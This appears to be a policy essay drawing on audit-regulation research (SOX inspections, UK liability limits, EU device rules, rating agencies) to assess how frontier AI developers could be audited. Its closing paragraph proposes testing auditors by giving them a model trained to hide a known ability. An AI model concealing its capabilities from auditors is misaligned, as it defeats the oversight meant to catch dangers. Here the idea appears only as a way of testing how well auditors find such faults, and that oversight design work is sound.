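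*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left had avoided the profession's peer reviews or failed to follow PCAOB rules more often than those that stayed, and reviewers had criticised them more severely. Their clients' next auditors were more likely than the departing firms had been to warn that a client might not survive the coming year. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved audits by driving weaker firms out.

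Fargher, Jiang and Yu (2018), in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, checked this conclusion by looking at how likely clients were to have to correct their accounts later, and how far reported profits depended on adjustments left to managers' judgement. On these measures, they did not find that the departing firms had been any worse than the small firms that stayed.

Both results could be right. A firm that avoids reviewers and keeps poor records may still sign mostly accurate accounts, especially if its clients are simple, honest businesses. In that case, inspections would remove firms with bad procedures without making many opinions more accurate. A regulator of AI auditors that mainly checked their paperwork could have the same effect.

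The PCAOB's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes. The Act applied to all auditors of listed companies at about the same time, and it also gave company managers new duties. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act was the cause was weak.

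Inspection also did not clearly help clients choose a good auditor. Lennox and Pittman (2009) found that clients did not see the PCAOB's inspection reports as a useful guide to audit quality. One possible reason is that the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

The supply of auditors recovered slowly. Kitto, Lamoreaux and Williams counted 388 firms that audited listed companies for the first time between 2004 and 2017 (*The Quality of Audit Firms Entering the Public Company Audit Market*, 2020). Individual auditors were scarce for longer than the rule-makers might have expected, because training and certification take several years. Andrew Sutherland, an accounting professor at MIT Sloan, says the shortage has eased but calls it "a cautionary tale for future regulatory changes".

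Audits can be good even when there are few auditors. Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* describes a study by Ciconte and Kitto of the Big Four's audits of American listed companies from 2008 to 2016. Where unusually high profits persisted from year to year, a sign of weak competition, the auditors worked fewer hours and the audits were better. Ciconte and Kitto are cautious about the cause. The study also compares audits within four large, closely inspected firms, so it is weak evidence that a market of three new AI auditors would produce good audits.

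### What happens when liability changes

The most useful study of liability limits is *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012). From 2001, British audit firms could become limited liability partnerships. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets loses a $150 million lawsuit. In an ordinary partnership, all the partners could have to pay the remaining $100 million from their personal wealth, but in a limited liability partnership only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk.

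Lennox and Li followed 95 firms and nearly 393,000 audits from 1999 to 2008. They compared changes at the 38 firms that switched during that period with changes at the 57 that did not. They found no significant drop in audit quality on three measures, including how often auditors qualified their opinions, and no significant change in fees or market shares. However, the firms that switched took on a larger share of listed companies, which are riskier clients.

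That last finding supports the argument that limiting liability could persuade cautious firms to audit frontier developers. The main finding is less relevant to the much broader immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs, because the British firms could still lose all their assets and their negligent partners could still lose their homes. In addition, about 97% of the audits were of private companies, whose accounts fewer people rely on.

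Evidence from China suggests the opposite. Lennox and Li discuss a study of Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004, which found that partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely than limited companies to qualify their opinions. When China later made its audit firms give up limited company status, putting negligent partners' personal wealth at risk, qualified opinions became more common and fees rose. One explanation Lennox and Li offer for the difference is that Britain has other institutions that keep auditors careful. Frontier AI auditing has few such institutions yet, so the Chinese evidence may be more relevant to it.

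The client's liability may matter more than the auditor's. Temple University (2025) summarises a study of American states that changed a rule on whether auditors sued by outsiders can blame the client's negligence. The study compared companies in those states with companies elsewhere, using data from 2000 to 2015. When a change put more liability on clients, fewer of them later had to correct their accounts, and they paid higher audit fees, apparently because they wanted better audits. The number of corrections did not change significantly when a change put more liability on auditors. This fits Weil's case for making developers pay for the harm their models cause, though a catastrophe, unlike an accounting error, cannot be corrected afterwards.

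Contracts can also limit what a client may claim from its auditor. Sun, Robinson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *The Effects of the Extant Clauses Limiting Auditor Liability on Audit Fees* that regulators' and shareholders' opposition to these clauses was probably unwarranted. But companies and auditors choose whether to agree to such clauses, so those that do may differ from the rest.

### Medical devices: too few approved assessors

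After the breast-implant scandal, the EU tightened its rules for the notified bodies that certify medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made every notified body apply for approval again and meet stricter requirements on expertise and independence. It also required manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence, so each device took longer to assess.

The regulation took effect in May 2021, and most certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. According to the European Commission, by October 2022 notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new rules and issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals risked losing devices they relied on. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, if manufacturers met certain conditions.

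The stricter rules for notified bodies were only part of the cause. The pandemic also disrupted inspections, and some manufacturers applied late. But the episode shows how a shortage can undermine a licensing reform. To keep devices available, the EU had to let manufacturers keep using certificates from the system it had decided was too weak. A government that postponed audits of frontier developers would have no earlier certificates to rely on.

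### Credit ratings: agencies that refused

The American credit-rating agencies had enough capacity in 2010 but refused to accept more liability. Until then, a company selling bonds could quote its credit ratings in the offering documents without the agencies' consent. The rule that allowed this protected the agencies from lawsuits under section 11 of the Securities Act. Congress removed the protection in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Cleary Gottlieb's *Ratings Disclosures in Registered Offerings* (2010), a law firm's note from the day before the change took effect on 22 July, warned that the main agencies were unwilling to consent.

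This was a serious problem for bonds backed by pools of loans, because a separate rule required their offering documents to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reports that Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from the documents, which derailed a sale by Ford's lending company. According to Hamilton (2011), the public market for these bonds froze on 22 July.

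The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, relented the same day. Its staff said that for six months they would not act against Ford for leaving the ratings out. The SEC (2010) extended this relief in a letter of 23 November. An industry representative quoted in American Banker's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* said the whole public market would otherwise have closed in late January.

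The Massachusetts Attorney General, Martha Coakley, objected that the relief undermined Congress's reform. According to Hamilton, she also pointed out that the SEC could have recognised new agencies that were willing to accept liability. The SEC did not do so, so nobody found out whether such agencies would have come forward or what they would have charged. The relief was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw it.

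The agencies had unusual leverage because the law made their cooperation necessary for a sale and the market had almost no time to adjust to the change. AI auditors in Illinois would have less leverage, because developers do not need their approval to release a model. If Congress or a state made an auditor's approval a condition of release, the big accounting firms could put the government in much the same position as the agencies put the SEC.

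### When governments leave safety judgements to private auditors

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare nine audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* to work out who should audit advanced AI. Eight are American, including those for certifying aircraft, approving medical software, checking cybersecurity at nuclear plants, authorising radio devices and auditing companies' accounts. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

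For each regime, the researchers scored features of the industry and the audit, such as the potential harm to outsiders, how well people understand the risk, and how sensitive the information is. They then compared the scores with how much of the auditing a public body does itself. Public bodies tend to do more where the risks are severe or uncertain, where checking is costly or involves secrets, and where a few companies dominate the industry. At nuclear plants, for example, public bodies judge the evidence on cybersecurity themselves. Private auditors do most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where there are many audits, the potential harm is smaller, and auditors can check claims without long trials.

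Based on this evidence, Stein and colleagues would let auditors chosen by the company handle well-understood risks that can be tested by standard procedures. They think private auditors under public supervision could carry out governance audits and most security audits of AI developers. They want public bodies directly involved in testing the most dangerous capabilities when the tests need deep access to a model. This involvement could require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU.

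The Illinois compliance audit fits this division fairly well, but the FRONTIER Act's IVOs do not, because they would be private firms, chosen by the developer, that judge the most dangerous risks.

The comparison describes how governments divide the work but does not measure the quality of the audits. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works better when the type of auditor suits the risk. Some of their measures are rough, such as the number of news search results as a gauge of public concern. Aviation regulators may do more of their own auditing because it works better, or because of political decisions made decades ago.

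### How well the evidence transfers to frontier AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, so the researchers could assign auditors at random. If there were ten frontier developers and four qualified auditors, and conflicts of interest ruled out two of the auditors for each developer, the random draw would be between two firms. A developer that feared one of them could disqualify it by offering it a consulting contract. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn the client's business, as they would at a frontier developer.

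Payment from a central fund would transfer more easily, because a regulator could collect the same fee from each of ten developers as easily as from hundreds. Repeat checks could also work if a second team repeated part of every audit. For example, if an auditor had tested 60 controls, the second team could pick 12 at random and ask for the original logs.

With so few developers, it would be hard to find out whether any of this worked. Suppose a reform halved the share of audits that missed a serious lapse, from 40% to 20%. A standard trial would need about 80 audits under each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At ten audits a year, those 160 audits would take 16 years, by which time the models and the audit methods would have changed a great deal.

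Paying AI auditors by accuracy is difficult because evaluation methods are still changing. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that the auditor was wrong. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the one that found the danger may have used a newer, better method. A bonus for matching a second evaluator's results would discourage auditors from trying such methods.

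Accounting provides much more feedback than frontier AI on whether an audit opinion was right, because companies correct their accounts, go bankrupt or turn out to be frauds. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of evidence to argue that American audit opinions are extremely accurate, even though the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. An inspector can fault an auditor for gathering too little evidence even when the accounts are correct. In frontier AI, inspectors' findings might be almost the only measure of audit quality available.

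Catastrophes are too rare to reliably expose careless auditors. Suppose that each careless approval brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe. If auditors carelessly approved ten developers every year for ten years, there would still be about a 37% chance that no catastrophe occurred.

An overseer could create some feedback by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With a developer's help, an overseer could mark a cancelled safety test as complete in a copy of the records, or give the auditor a model trained to hide a known ability. This would show whether the auditor could find faults the overseer had thought of, but not whether it would notice a danger nobody had anticipated.
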